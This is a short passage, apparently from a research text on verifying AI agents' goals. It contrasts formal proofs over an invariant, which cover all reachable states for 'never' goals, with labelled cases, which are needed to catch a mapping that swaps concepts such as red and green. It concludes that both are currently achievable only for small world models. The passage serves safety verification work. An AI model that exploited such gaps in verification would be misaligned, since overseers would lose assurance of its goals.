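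A proof covers every state inside the invariant, so it justifies carrying over a "never" goal however hard the agent searches. But a proof can succeed even if φ swaps red and green, so the team would still need labelled cases to rule that out. We would therefore want both for any goal that mattered, and at present a team could get both only for world models about as small as those in the first rows of the competition table.
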